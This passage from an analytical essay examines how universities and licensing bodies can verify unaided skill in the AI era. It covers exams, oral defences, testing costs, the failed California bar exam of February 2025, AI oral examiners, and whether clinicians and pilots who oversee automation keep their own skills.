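### What a short exam can't test

Some opponents of the regulator's advice object to something it did not propose. Rust (2026), in *Don't throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, points out that The Guardian summarised the advice as a return to "traditional exams", although the study uses the word "traditional" only once, in describing the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments. Supervised tests also include a nurse treating a simulated patient in front of an examiner and a musician giving a recital.

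Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, objects more broadly, calling a push for in-person assessment the "worst thing" that universities could do about AI (Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026)). Coate thinks such exams test students' skills poorly, a view that resembles the earlier argument for testing people with the tools they will use at work.

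Chirikov, whose study of Texas grades found the largest effect of AI, warns against relying on exams. In Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026), he accepts that oral exams and in-class writing are useful for checking independent performance, but says a short test can't assess well the sustained work that a research paper or an app takes. He adds that moving everything to exams would narrow both what universities teach and what they measure.

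A student writing a history dissertation has several months to find a question worth asking, read sources that turn out to be useless, and abandon an argument that the evidence doesn't support. A three-hour exam tests almost none of this. If only exams count, sensible students will spend those months memorising material for likely questions and sensible lecturers will help them, so the university would have better evidence, but of less valuable skills.

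This is a strong reason to keep dissertations, but not to trust their marks. According to Constantin, an MIT committee found that AI can now produce credible responses to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum. A dissertation that a student wrote unobserved may therefore reveal no more about their ability to do long research than an exam does. It may also reveal less than the exam about their knowledge of history, because the exam tests the student's own ability, though in a narrower skill.

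The dissertation may still be the best way to *teach* research. Rust wants to protect formative assessment, which is work that students do mainly to learn. Telescoper's rule would allow this, since lecturers could still set essays and comment on them. But students with many deadlines may neglect work that earns no marks, so removing coursework from the grade could narrow what they learn even if the coursework stays on the syllabus.

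Ofqual, England's exam regulator, plans to propose changes to the coursework in A-level history and the three English A-levels, which students take at about 18. If those changes go ahead, researchers could compare how much extended writing students do before and after.

### Speed, nerves and disability

Supervised tests can also misjudge individuals. Most have a time limit, so slow writers lose marks on questions they could have answered. Some people freeze in an exam hall. These disadvantages affect the same people each time, unlike ordinary luck.

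The simple model from earlier can give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose exam conditions help or hurt each student by an amount that is unrelated to skill and has a standard deviation of n. The correlation between exam score and skill is then

r = s / √(s² + e² + n²),

where s is again the spread in skill and e the spread in luck.

Chan and Ahn's data from 2020 can help us guess n. The in-person and online scores correlated at 0.59, whereas two honest exams under the same conditions would correlate at 0.67 in the example with s = 10 and e = 7. If nobody cheated and exam-room conditions caused the whole shortfall, n would be about 6.6 points, and the in-person exam's correlation with skill would be 0.72 instead of 0.82. That is a substantial loss, but in the same example a take-home exam's correlation with skill falls to 0.65 if only a tenth of the class gives the exam to AI.

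This estimate is crude because it depends on the amount of luck assumed in the example and, if the online exams also had time limits, misses much of the effect of speed. Still, it suggests that nerves would have to affect scores very strongly to make supervised exams a worse measure than unsupervised exams that many students have AI complete. The Brown midterm supports the same conclusion, since even a generous allowance for anxiety did not explain the results.

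Even if the average effect is modest, a particular candidate might lose 15 points in every exam. Repeating the exam won't reveal the problem, because the second score will be low too. Examiners can help most by removing time pressure where speed is not part of the skill. If nearly everyone finishes with time to spare, slow writers lose little, and extra time for disabled candidates gives them no advantage over others. If most candidates run out of time, extra time would help almost anyone, so disputes over who deserves it matter much more.

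Adjustments can also conflict with security. The LSAT offers some candidates extra time or a paper test, and since August 2026 it has allowed remote testing case by case (WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* (2026)). A human supervisor watches remote candidates live, which is easier to arrange for a small group than for 40% of candidates.

AI creates a harder problem because some disabled students and people working in a second language rely on it to take part in their courses. The regulator's study recognises these benefits but recommends tests that exclude AI. Which uses to allow should depend on what the test measures. Software that reads a chemistry question aloud does none of the chemistry, so a dyslexic student can use it without making the result less trustworthy. Software that reorganises a student's paragraphs would also be harmless in that exam if the marks were only for the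 science, but in a writing exam it would do part of what the exam measures.

### Oral exams

In a face-to-face oral exam, the examiner can follow up on whatever the student says. In a written exam, a student may give a correct formula that they memorised without understanding. An oral examiner can ask why the formula applies, then change one condition and ask what happens. Such follow-up questions make oral exams particularly good at telling understanding from recall, and make answers harder to prepare in advance.

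Oral exams also favour some students over others. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, objects that they reward students who think fast and speak comfortably, and penalise those who think slowly and write well. Goldbach's company sells a competing solution, software that records how students write, but the objection is reasonable. Examiners also can't mark a spoken answer anonymously, as they can a written script, so a student's accent and manner may influence the result.

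Short oral exams are also unreliable. Suppose a student can answer half of the questions an examiner might ask, and passing requires good answers to 80% of those asked. The student has a 19% chance of passing with five questions and about a 2% chance with fifteen. A ten-minute conversation can reveal that a student knows nothing about their essay, but it can't reliably distinguish a B from a C.

Examiners can reduce these problems by asking everyone the same opening questions, giving students a few minutes to think, and having a second person mark a recording. Shared questions make marks easier to compare, but students examined in the morning can pass them on to those examined in the afternoon, so examiners need several equivalent sets.

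### Combining secure and open assessments

Many universities are combining exams with coursework, because exams don't test extended work and coursework no longer shows who did the work. There are several ways to combine them, each supporting a different claim about the student.

The Universities of Bath and Sydney use a "two-lane" model, in which each assessment either takes place in a closed setting without AI or assumes that students will use AI. This removes the most troublesome kind of assessment, where students work at home under an unenforceable ban on AI that puts those who obey it at a disadvantage.

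A good result in the closed lane is evidence that the student could do those tasks alone at that time. In the open lane, it is evidence of what the student can do with help, but only if the task needs a real contribution from the student, as in Peh and colleagues' model.

Averaging the two lanes would lose much of this information. A student with 90 in the closed lane and 50 in the open one has the same average as a student with those marks reversed, but an employer might want the first to check an AI system's calculations and the second to produce reports with it. Universities could avoid this by printing the two marks separately. Policy Exchange also calls for more detailed degree classifications, to show what a graduate has learned (Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report*).

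A university also has to decide how many secure assessments it needs. Chirikov suggests that departments review their courses to identify the skills students must be able to show independently. If each skill were tested by a single exam, the result would depend too much on luck. In the example above, a student whose ability is 7 points above the pass mark has a 16% chance of failing one exam, but a 4% chance of failing on the average of three.

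Another approach is to keep one overall mark but require students to pass a supervised part. Suppose coursework and an exam each count for half, and the pass mark is 40. A student whose AI-written coursework scores 90 has 45 points overall and passes even with a blank exam script. If the course also requires at least 40 in the exam, that student fails.

The requirement supports the claim that everyone who passed reached a minimum standard unaided, which is what a licensing body most needs to know, but it doesn't support finer distinctions. The same coursework with an exam mark of 40 gives an average of 65, which in England is normally an upper second, the second-highest class of degree. An employer would be wrong to read that average as evidence of good unaided ability.

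For long work, the best option is often an oral defence, in which a student hands in a dissertation or program and then answers questions about it. Students still do the months of research that critics of exams want to protect. A good defence shows that the student understands the work and can justify its choices, but not that they wrote it, because a diligent student could study an AI-written dissertation thoroughly. A poor defence doesn't prove cheating, since many programming students struggled to explain their code even before ChatGPT.

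Examiners can learn more by asking for new work on the spot. They might give an economics student a different assumption and ask how the main result would change, or watch a programmer add a feature. Someone who does this well could probably have done much of the original project, whether or not they did.

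## What does verification cost, and who pays for it?

Exams, oral defences and live demonstrations all take more organising than collecting an essay. Someone has to find a room, watch the candidates, write questions nobody has seen, and adjust the arrangements for people who need it. The cost per candidate can range from a dollar to more than a thousand, depending on what the exam asks for and how many people share the setup cost.

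### Rooms, supervisors and questions

The University of Illinois has some of the cheapest supervised exams on record. Students book a slot in a room of locked-down computers, and a program marks their answers. *Every University Should Have a Computer-Based Testing Facility* (Zilles, West and colleagues, 2019) puts the cost at $1 to $2 per exam, including scheduling, supervision, marking and supplies but not the space. Commercial supervision cost about ten times as much.

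These researchers helped run the centre and were arguing for others like it, but later staffing figures make their estimate believable. *Reflections on 10 years of Operating a Computer-based Testing Facility* (Sosnowski, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 60 student employees each supervised for at least six hours a week, and that the centre gave over 6,000 exams a week. That is roughly four minutes of supervision per exam, or about $1 if the students earn $15 an hour, plus the cost of four permanent staff.

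The centre keeps its costs down by spreading exams over several days. In 2019 an 85-seat room, open about 12 hours a day, could serve classes of more than 500. Students who took an exam early could tell their friends what was on it, so the software gives each student different numbers and draws each problem from a pool. Zilles and colleagues cite a study in which pools of two to four problems were enough to make the advantage from tips statistically insignificant.

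Lecturers have to write the problems and the code that varies and marks them. Zilles and colleagues call this the biggest obstacle to using the centre, and say the work is worthwhile only in courses with hundreds of students. If a secure set of questions takes $20,000 of staff time, it costs $20 per candidate for 1,000 candidates but $400 per candidate for 50. The $1 to $2 figure also doesn't apply to essays, which people usually have to mark.

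Equipment does not have to cost much. George Washington University's *Computing and Testing Lab* describes a 48-computer room with a total budget of about $4,000, mostly for networking hardware and a student's work on the software. Berkeley opened a 100-seat centre on 31 August 2026 with nearly 40,000 hours of student exams already scheduled for the autumn (Fox, in *Computer-Based Testing at UC Berkeley*), or about 400 hours per seat.

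Supervision costs far more when a candidate has to arrange it alone. Eastern Illinois University lists a fee of $25 an hour to supervise students from other colleges, so supervising a three-hour exam costs $75.

### What an oral exam costs

Suppose a course has 200 students, and two examiners question each of them together for 20 minutes. That takes about 133 staff hours, not counting time to prepare questions and schedule students. Working seven hours a day, the two examiners would need nine and a half days. At $25 an hour, this would cost about $3,300, or $17 per student, and much more if the examiners were professors.

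Reported workloads in real courses are similar. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites one course in which examining 40 students took 20 hours of the final exam week.

Written exams also take staff time, because people have to mark them. If a script takes 20 minutes to mark, 200 scripts take 67 hours, the same as oral exams for the same number of students with one examiner who decides the mark on the spot. Most of the extra time for oral exams comes from adding a second examiner. A department could save much of that time by recording every exam and having a second person mark a random fifth of the recordings, which would bring the total to 80 hours.

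### Can an AI system conduct the exam?

At New York University's Stern School of Business, students in a course on AI product management handed in good written work but often couldn't explain their own decisions in class. Their teachers built an AI examiner that talks to each student about their project and then about a case from the course. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) reports on its use as the final exam for 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026.

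Marking cost $0.29 per exam in the autumn and about $0.96 in the spring. A $99 monthly subscription covered the voice system. At the full price for voice, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human examiners at $25 an hour would have cost $750 for 36 students, or about $21 each. Writing a new exam also took four to eight hours.

Three AI models marked each transcript separately, then read each other's marks and reasons and revised their own. After revision, the share of marks on which all three agreed exactly rose from 29% to 74% in the autumn and from 49% to 86% in the spring. The higher agreement is weak evidence that the marks were right, because markers who have seen each other's scores may converge even if the marks are wrong.

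The only comparison with human markers was informal. The instructor and a teaching assistant marked all 36 autumn exams, and the instructor's marks were close to those of the most lenient model. After reading the quotations the stricter models used to justify their deductions, the instructor accepted most of the lower marks. The instructor may have been right, but a fair test would have experts mark the transcripts without seeing the models' reasons.

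Challen and Zilles ran a smaller trial at Illinois, in which students typed their answers to an AI examiner. Eleven students made 41 attempts, and the median cost was $0.27. The examiner gave its top grade to 20 of the 40 attempts it graded, but another model that later read the complete transcripts gave that grade to only two. The examiner had been asking detailed questions that largely supplied the answers, then giving students full credit. In a later test, a simulated student who knew everything but volunteered nothing got the top grade, although the marking rules allowed at most the second-highest.

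Human markers disagree too. The two researchers independently regraded ten of the transcripts and agreed on six, while two AI markers reading complete transcripts agreed on seven. Challen and Zilles also cite a British exam for physicians in which the examiner's strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. So an imperfect AI examiner could still mark as consistently as people do, but these trials are too small to show whether it marks as accurately.

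About two-thirds of the students who answered surveys on the Stern exam thought it tested their real understanding (70% in the autumn and 66% in the spring). But 83% in the autumn found it more stressful than a written exam. The AI examiner often asked several questions at once, interrupted students who were thinking, and spoke in a professor's cloned voice that some called aggressive. After repairs, the share who found the exam more stressful fell to 63% in the spring. Even then, 53% preferred written exams and only 25% preferred an AI oral exam.

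The Stern exam's biggest weakness is security, because students took it at home and recorded themselves on a webcam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that a fluent student could repeat answers from a second AI system without leaving a trace in the transcript or video. NYU Stern's *Viva*, the website for the system, lists more than 2,500 students at over 20 universities, so this weakness matters well beyond one course. Illinois piloted a remedy by running its typed exam on supervised, locked-down computers. Typing suits a shared room better than speaking, and a seat there would add only a dollar or two to the cost.

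| Format | Cost per candidate | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois test centre, machine-marked | $1 to $2 | Space and question writing |
| Supervision at Eastern Illinois University, three hours | $75 | Travel, question writing and marking |
| Human oral exam, 20 minutes, two examiners at $25 an hour | $17 | Preparation, scheduling and space |
| Stern AI oral exam, 30 minutes | $3.40 | Supervision, exam writing and human checks |
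| Illinois AI typed exam | $0.27 | Supervision, exam writing and human checks |

### The California bar exam

The State Bar of California tried to save money on its licensing exam for lawyers, but the attempt ended up costing more. It holds the two-day exam every February and July. According to the California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026), the fund that pays for the exam was heading for insolvency. In May 2024 the State Bar estimated that the two 2025 exams would cost $8.4 million in person, but $4.4 million if candidates could choose to take them remotely.

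The hope of saving money was reasonable. The exams cost $5.3 million in 2021, when the pandemic made them mostly remote, compared with an average of $7.7 million a year from 2022 to 2024. But staff had to review thousands of recordings for signs of cheating, and the State Bar decided that the technology could not protect the exam's integrity. For 2025 it hired a different company, Meazure Learning, to supervise candidates remotely and at test sites.

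The State Bar also needed new questions to offer the exam remotely, because the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which supplies the multiple-choice questions for the national exam, doesn't allow remote use of them. A question may take up to three years to develop, but the State Bar gave itself six months to produce a full set. The questions came mainly from the test-preparation company Kaplan and from an older exam for first-year law students. When some topics were missing, another contractor used AI to write questions on them. The State Bar dropped 29 of the 200 questions from scoring, four more than it had planned.

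About 4,200 people took the exam on 25 and 26 February 2025, roughly two-thirds of them remotely. In a survey afterwards, 53% of respondents reported crashes and 57% reported freezes. More than two-thirds said they could not copy and paste, and about 400 could not open the documents for one of the tasks. Nearly 1,100 said the supervisors seemed untrained. A trial run in November had exposed similar problems, but the State Bar had not made sure that Meazure fixed them.

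These failures were mainly technical and administrative, and cheating with AI didn't cause them. They show how a budget can leave out the work that makes an exam reliable, but not that remote exams must fail.

The February exam alone cost $5.1 million, compared with about $3.9 million for half the usual yearly cost. The $5.1 million includes $1.4 million that the State Bar has withheld from Meazure. The contracts with Meazure came to $3.2 million, and the California State Auditor (2026) lists $1.2 million of that in an amendment signed four days before the exam. Refunds and fee waivers also reduced revenue by at least $4 million.

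The State Bar also changed the scoring, with the state Supreme Court's approval where required. It lowered the pass mark, estimated scores for blank answers, counted the higher of two markers' scores, and replaced some candidates' scores on the practical task with their essay scores. These changes raised the pass rate from an estimated 36% to 65%, turning about 1,200 fails into passes. Some of those 1,200 candidates would have passed if their computers had worked. But the pass rate had been about 34% in the three previous Februaries, so unless this group was unusually strong, most of them would probably have failed a normal exam. A pass from that sitting is therefore weaker evidence of competence than a pass from an earlier one.

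The court ordered an in-person exam for July 2025, according to Daily Journal's *State Bar poised to cut ties with exam vendor after widespread failures* (2025). The exam also went back to the national multiple-choice questions, according to *California’s February 2025 Bar Exam Sees Record-High 56% Pass Rate* (2025), which was written before the last scoring changes. The State Bar of California (2026) accepts the auditor's recommendations but disputes some of the findings, and is suing Meazure.

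### Measuring a group takes far fewer tests

A licensing body has to test every candidate, so its bill grows with each one. A university that only wants to know what share of its students can do something without AI can test a random sample. To estimate a pass rate to within a margin d at 95% confidence, it needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the true pass rate. The number is largest when p is 0.5. With a margin of 5 percentage points, n is then 384.2, so 385 people are enough, however large the group.

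Testing 385 students with the oral exam described above takes 257 staff hours. Testing all the students at a university of 40,000 would take almost 27,000 hours, and the university would learn little more about the overall pass rate.

Greater precision quickly gets expensive, though, because it requires testing many more people. Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points takes about 1,540 people. A university that wants a separate figure for each of 20 large departments, with a 5-point margin, needs about 385 students from each, or 7,700 in all.

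The people drawn also have to attend. If 80% attend and 70% of those pass, the pass rate for everyone drawn could be from 56% to 76%, depending on how the absentees would have done, before allowing for sampling error. Students who struggle have more reason to stay away, as the departures before the Brown final suggest. Those who attend may not try hard if the result doesn't count.

### Random checks on coursework

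A university could also pick pieces of coursework at random and ask the students to redo part of them under supervision. If it picked enough pieces, the results would show how far coursework marks overstate what students can do unaided, and in which courses.

Random audits would not certify the students who were not selected. If 80% of the audited students can do the work, an employer knows that about 80% of the others probably can too, but not which ones. If 100 students in a class of 1,000 have outsourced an assignment, auditing 5% of the class will find about five of them.

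Repeated audits reach more people. If each of a student's 20 essays over a degree has a 10% chance of being audited, the student has an 88% chance of at least one audit. A student who outsources all 20 will therefore probably have outsourced work audited, but one who outsources only two has just a 19% chance of having either essay audited.

Whether audits deter cheating depends on what happens to people who do badly in them. Suppose a student would get 60 for their own essay and 90 for an AI system's. If they submit the AI system's essay, they skip the work, so they would get only 30 if they had to redo it under supervision. If the audit mark simply replaces the essay mark, outsourcing gains 30 marks when there is no audit and loses 30 when there is one, so it raises the student's expected mark unless the chance of an audit is at least one half. Heavier penalties would deter cheating with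 fewer audits, but they would also fall on honest students who had a bad day, because a bad performance doesn't prove cheating.

Teachers can also sample the work instead of the students. Zilles and colleagues report that teachers in one Illinois programming course stopped collecting four of the eleven assignments. Students instead rewrote a random fifth of each of those four at the test centre. They couldn't predict which part they would get, so they had to be able to write any of it, and the course got evidence about every student in a fraction of the time that testing whole assignments would take. Fewer students failed the final that year than the year before, though the course had also moved its midterms onto computers.

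### Who pays?

The University of Illinois' *Computer-Based Proctoring* explains that two colleges there cover the cost of the test centre, so lecturers and their departments pay nothing to use it. Distance learners often have to arrange their own supervision. UC Berkeley Summer Sessions' *Online courses requiring an in person or proctored final exam* did not allow online supervision and required students taking the exam off site to find an in-person supervisor with no personal or professional connection to them and get that person approved. At Eastern Illinois University's rate, such a student would pay $375 for five three-hour exams.

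Rural candidates may have to travel long distances to test in person. LSAC, which runs the LSAT, allows remote testing because of distance only for people who can document that they live more than 180 miles or three hours from a test centre. Someone who lives 170 miles away, and just under three hours by car, would not qualify, and the 340-mile round trip would cost $170 at 50 cents a mile. Three weeks before the bar exam in California, 14% of in-state candidates who had registered to take it in person, and had no special arrangements, had no site within 50 miles. The State Bar added three more sites.

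Remote exams move other costs onto candidates. After the trial run in California, Meazure raised the minimum memory, processor and internet speed requirements for candidates' computers, and anyone who skipped a compulsory practice exam lost their place and their fee.

Disabled candidates may find both formats hard. Axios' *Blue books make an "out of step" campus comeback* (2026) reports some educators' objection that handwritten exams put many learners at a disadvantage. Typing removes part of the problem, but some people need a separate room or can't easily travel. LSAC's *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions* allows remote testing where a disability requires it. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* offers adjustments at its centres instead. That may not help people who find the journey difficult, such as the pregnant student in Accountancy Age's *Why the ACCA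 is pulling the plug on the ‘sofa professional’* (2025), who had avoided a six-hour round trip by taking her exams remotely.

ACCA has exam centres in more than 90 countries and allows remote exams in the others, which protects access in places too small or poor to support a centre. But if employers come to distrust remote passes, honest candidates there will suffer. The exception can also produce the odd result that a candidate a day's journey from the only centre in a large country has to travel, while one in a country with no centre can stay at home.

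Small professions have few candidates to share the cost of writing secure questions. California struggled with this even though it had more than 4,000 candidates. A profession that licenses 50 people a year may have to share an exam with other states or countries, as California did with its multiple-choice questions, or rely on watching candidates work.

### The cost of a false credential

These costs have to be weighed against the harm done by people who pass without the skill. If supervision adds c dollars per candidate and prevents a false pass for a share p of them, each false pass it prevents costs c/p. For example, if supervision and travel add $100 per candidate and prevent one false pass per 50 candidates, preventing each one costs $5,000. That is cheap if the candidate would have mishandled a patient's drugs or a client's case. At the same rate, a first-year quiz that costs $2 a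 seat to supervise would cost $100 per false pass prevented, which may still be worth paying if later courses build on the material.

Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of p or the harm for AI use. Researchers can measure how much coursework grades have risen, but not how many people hold a licence they would have failed to get without AI, or how much harm their mistakes have done. Nobody seems to have counted the capable candidates who give up because they can't reach a test centre, either.

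Without these figures, exam bodies are likely to decide based on the costs in their own accounts. These include rooms and supervisors, but not candidates' travel or what clients and patients lose when a licence is wrongly granted.

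## How can we know that people who oversee AI could do the work without it?

Many people who pass a licensing exam will later spend much of their time checking an AI system's work. The licence shows what they could do on the day of the exam. Years later, their employer may have only a record of what they and the AI system got right together.

### What the joint record hides

If an AI system inspecting machine parts catches 95% of the faulty ones and a human reviewer approves all its decisions, the pair also catches 95%, even though the reviewer adds nothing.

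A reviewer who works much harder could have the same record. Let a be the share of faults the AI catches, h the share of the AI's misses that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct alarms that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. The pair then catches

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)h.

The reviewer who approves everything catches none of the AI's misses and dismisses none of its correct alarms, so h and w are both 0. Another reviewer might catch 38% of the misses but dismiss 2% of the correct alarms. Together with the AI, this reviewer also catches 95%, because 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.95. The first reviewer needs to start checking the AI's work and the second needs to trust its alarms more, but their manager couldn't tell this from the total.

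A reviewer who catches a fifth of the AI's misses and never wrongly overrules it raises the total only from 95% to 96%. The real record is usually even less informative, because it leaves out faults that both the AI and the reviewer missed, unless they come to light later.

The same problem arises in colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera, mainly for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems help by drawing a box on the screen around anything suspicious. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that installed AI and fell slightly at the others. Among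 doctors whose rate had been below 40%, 55% reached 40% after the AI arrived, compared with 20% at hospitals without it.

This is good for patients, but a hospital that used 40% as its minimum standard would now pass many doctors who might still fall below it without AI. An editorial published with the study warned that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee had to work without it.

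To know what an overseer contributes, an organisation has to measure three things separately:

- skill with the AI off, meaning how well the person does the task alone;
- detection of the AI's errors, meaning how many of its wrong outputs the person notices while it is running;
- correct overruling, meaning how often the person acts on a justified doubt and how often they leave a correct output alone.

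People who can do the work without AI may still fail to catch its errors, as experienced radiologists did when they followed wrong AI advice. Spotting an error also helps only if the reviewer acts on it, which depends partly on the workplace. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that an expert who overrules an AI system may later have to defend that decision, so agreeing can feel safer.

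Ordinary work provides too few chances to measure how well reviewers catch faults that the AI misses, so someone has to set up a test. If 1% of cases contain a fault and the AI misses 5% of those, one case in 2,000 contains a missed fault. A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day will get one about once a month, and usually nobody will know it was there.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The commentary *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that Article 14 requires the companies that build these systems to design them so that overseers can interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people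 with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and must support them.

Neither article requires a test, a pass mark or regular rechecking. The abilities in Article 14 are for checking and intervening, so an overseer could arguably have them without being able to do the task. "Necessary competence" might include unaided skill where nobody could spot the errors without it, but the organisation has to work that out for itself. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies in practice point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show that someone has authority, but not that they are competent.

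These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amended text keeps the same sentence on competence (reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*). Organisations therefore have more time to develop tests of their overseers, but no new obligation to do so.

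### Do professionals lose the skill?

An old licence may not show that someone can still do the work without AI, because people may lose their skills while AI does the work. The best-known evidence of such a loss is the Polish study that found the fall in endoscopists' detection rates mentioned in the first section.

In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before this change and the three months after it (summarised in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They did 795 without AI before the change and 648 after it. Their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of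 finding an adenoma were 31% lower after adjusting for differences between the patients.

The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so something else may have changed. The most serious objection seems to be that the doctors may have been busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors would probably have found less. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether this happened.

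Recorded differences between the patients are a weaker explanation. The share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which should have raised the detection rate because men were more likely to have adenomas. Zhou still thinks unrecorded differences could have mattered.

Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. That is a fair objection to the word "deskilling", but the result would still be harmful. Zhou cites an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI was on. If doctors learn to wait for the AI's box and then search the same way without it, patients are worse off even though the doctors could do better if they tried.

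The fall may not have involved the most dangerous growths. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, and they found eight cancers in the second period compared with six in the first. However, these numbers are too small to rule out a real loss.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI and found only the study by Budzyń and colleagues. They call their own work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply printed with a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

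A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis differently. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | When the later unaided colonoscopies took place | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection later |
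|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | While the doctors used AI on other patients | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | After the clinics removed the AI | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | After the clinics removed the AI | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of detection to a 12% rise, which excludes a fall as large as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues, whose team includes one of the Polish study's authors, suggest that the effect may exist while doctors are using AI and wear off after they stop using it.

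There are other possible explanations. AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so they may have paid little attention to it and had no reason to search less carefully. The Norwegian count also leaves out the smallest growths, which may be mainly what the Polish doctors were missing. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and their last phase came on average about two years after the start, so ordinary progress could have hidden some loss of skill.

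A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish design because its doctors kept using AI on some patients throughout. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, reports that over three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at detection improved. The study took place at a single centre, and its authors included developers of the AI system.

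Its results also show how a detection rate can mislead. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East point out that doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of colonoscopies without AI but only 0.7% with it. They suspect that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura's team answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that there were only 47 such cancers, that they averaged two centimetres across, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. The reply is plausible, since a doctor is unlikely to overlook a growth of that size because of a box elsewhere on the screen. But an adenoma detection rate counts a tiny adenoma the same as a large one, so it can rise without doctors getting better at finding the growths that matter most.

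There is less evidence on trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that learning with AI was associated with better colonoscopies afterwards, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which pools five trials, identifies AI's effect on later unaided work as the priority for research.

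The studies make some loss of performance during AI use plausible, but they don't establish how common or lasting it is. A clinic can't tell from them how its own staff are affected, so van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule practice with the AI off.

Both proposals are hard to carry out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the fall and 820 from after it. The Polish study had an average of 76 per doctor in total. Switching the AI off may also harm patients. In the 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found an adenoma in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, so they might miss adenomas in eight more patients per 100 unaided colonoscopies, though many of these adenomas would be small. Van de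 Sande and colleagues allow for practice in simulation, which would avoid this risk to patients.

### Simulator checks for pilots

Airlines have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying. In a 2016 study that Budzyń and colleagues cite, Haslbeck and Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted how precisely pilots flew better than total experience did.

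Some flying skills may fade faster than the ability to handle the controls. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. People who oversee AI mainly need skills like these last two, because they have to understand what is going on and notice when something is wrong.

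Aviation rules require both practice and checks. American and European airline pilots generally need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. European airline pilots normally take a proficiency check every six months. American captains take one every year, with either another check or a simulator training session in between. An examiner can simulate an engine or autopilot failure to see how the pilot responds, and a pilot who fails the check can't return to normal flying until they pass. Regulators have been less strict about hand flying on ordinary flights. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote it, but did not set a minimum number of hours.

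The pilots in both studies were presumably subject to checks like these, and their skills still varied with practice. So the checks probably guarantee a minimum standard without keeping everyone's skills sharp. The checks are also scheduled, so a pilot can prepare and will be watching for trouble from the first minute, which is different from noticing a subtle fault nine hours into a quiet night flight.

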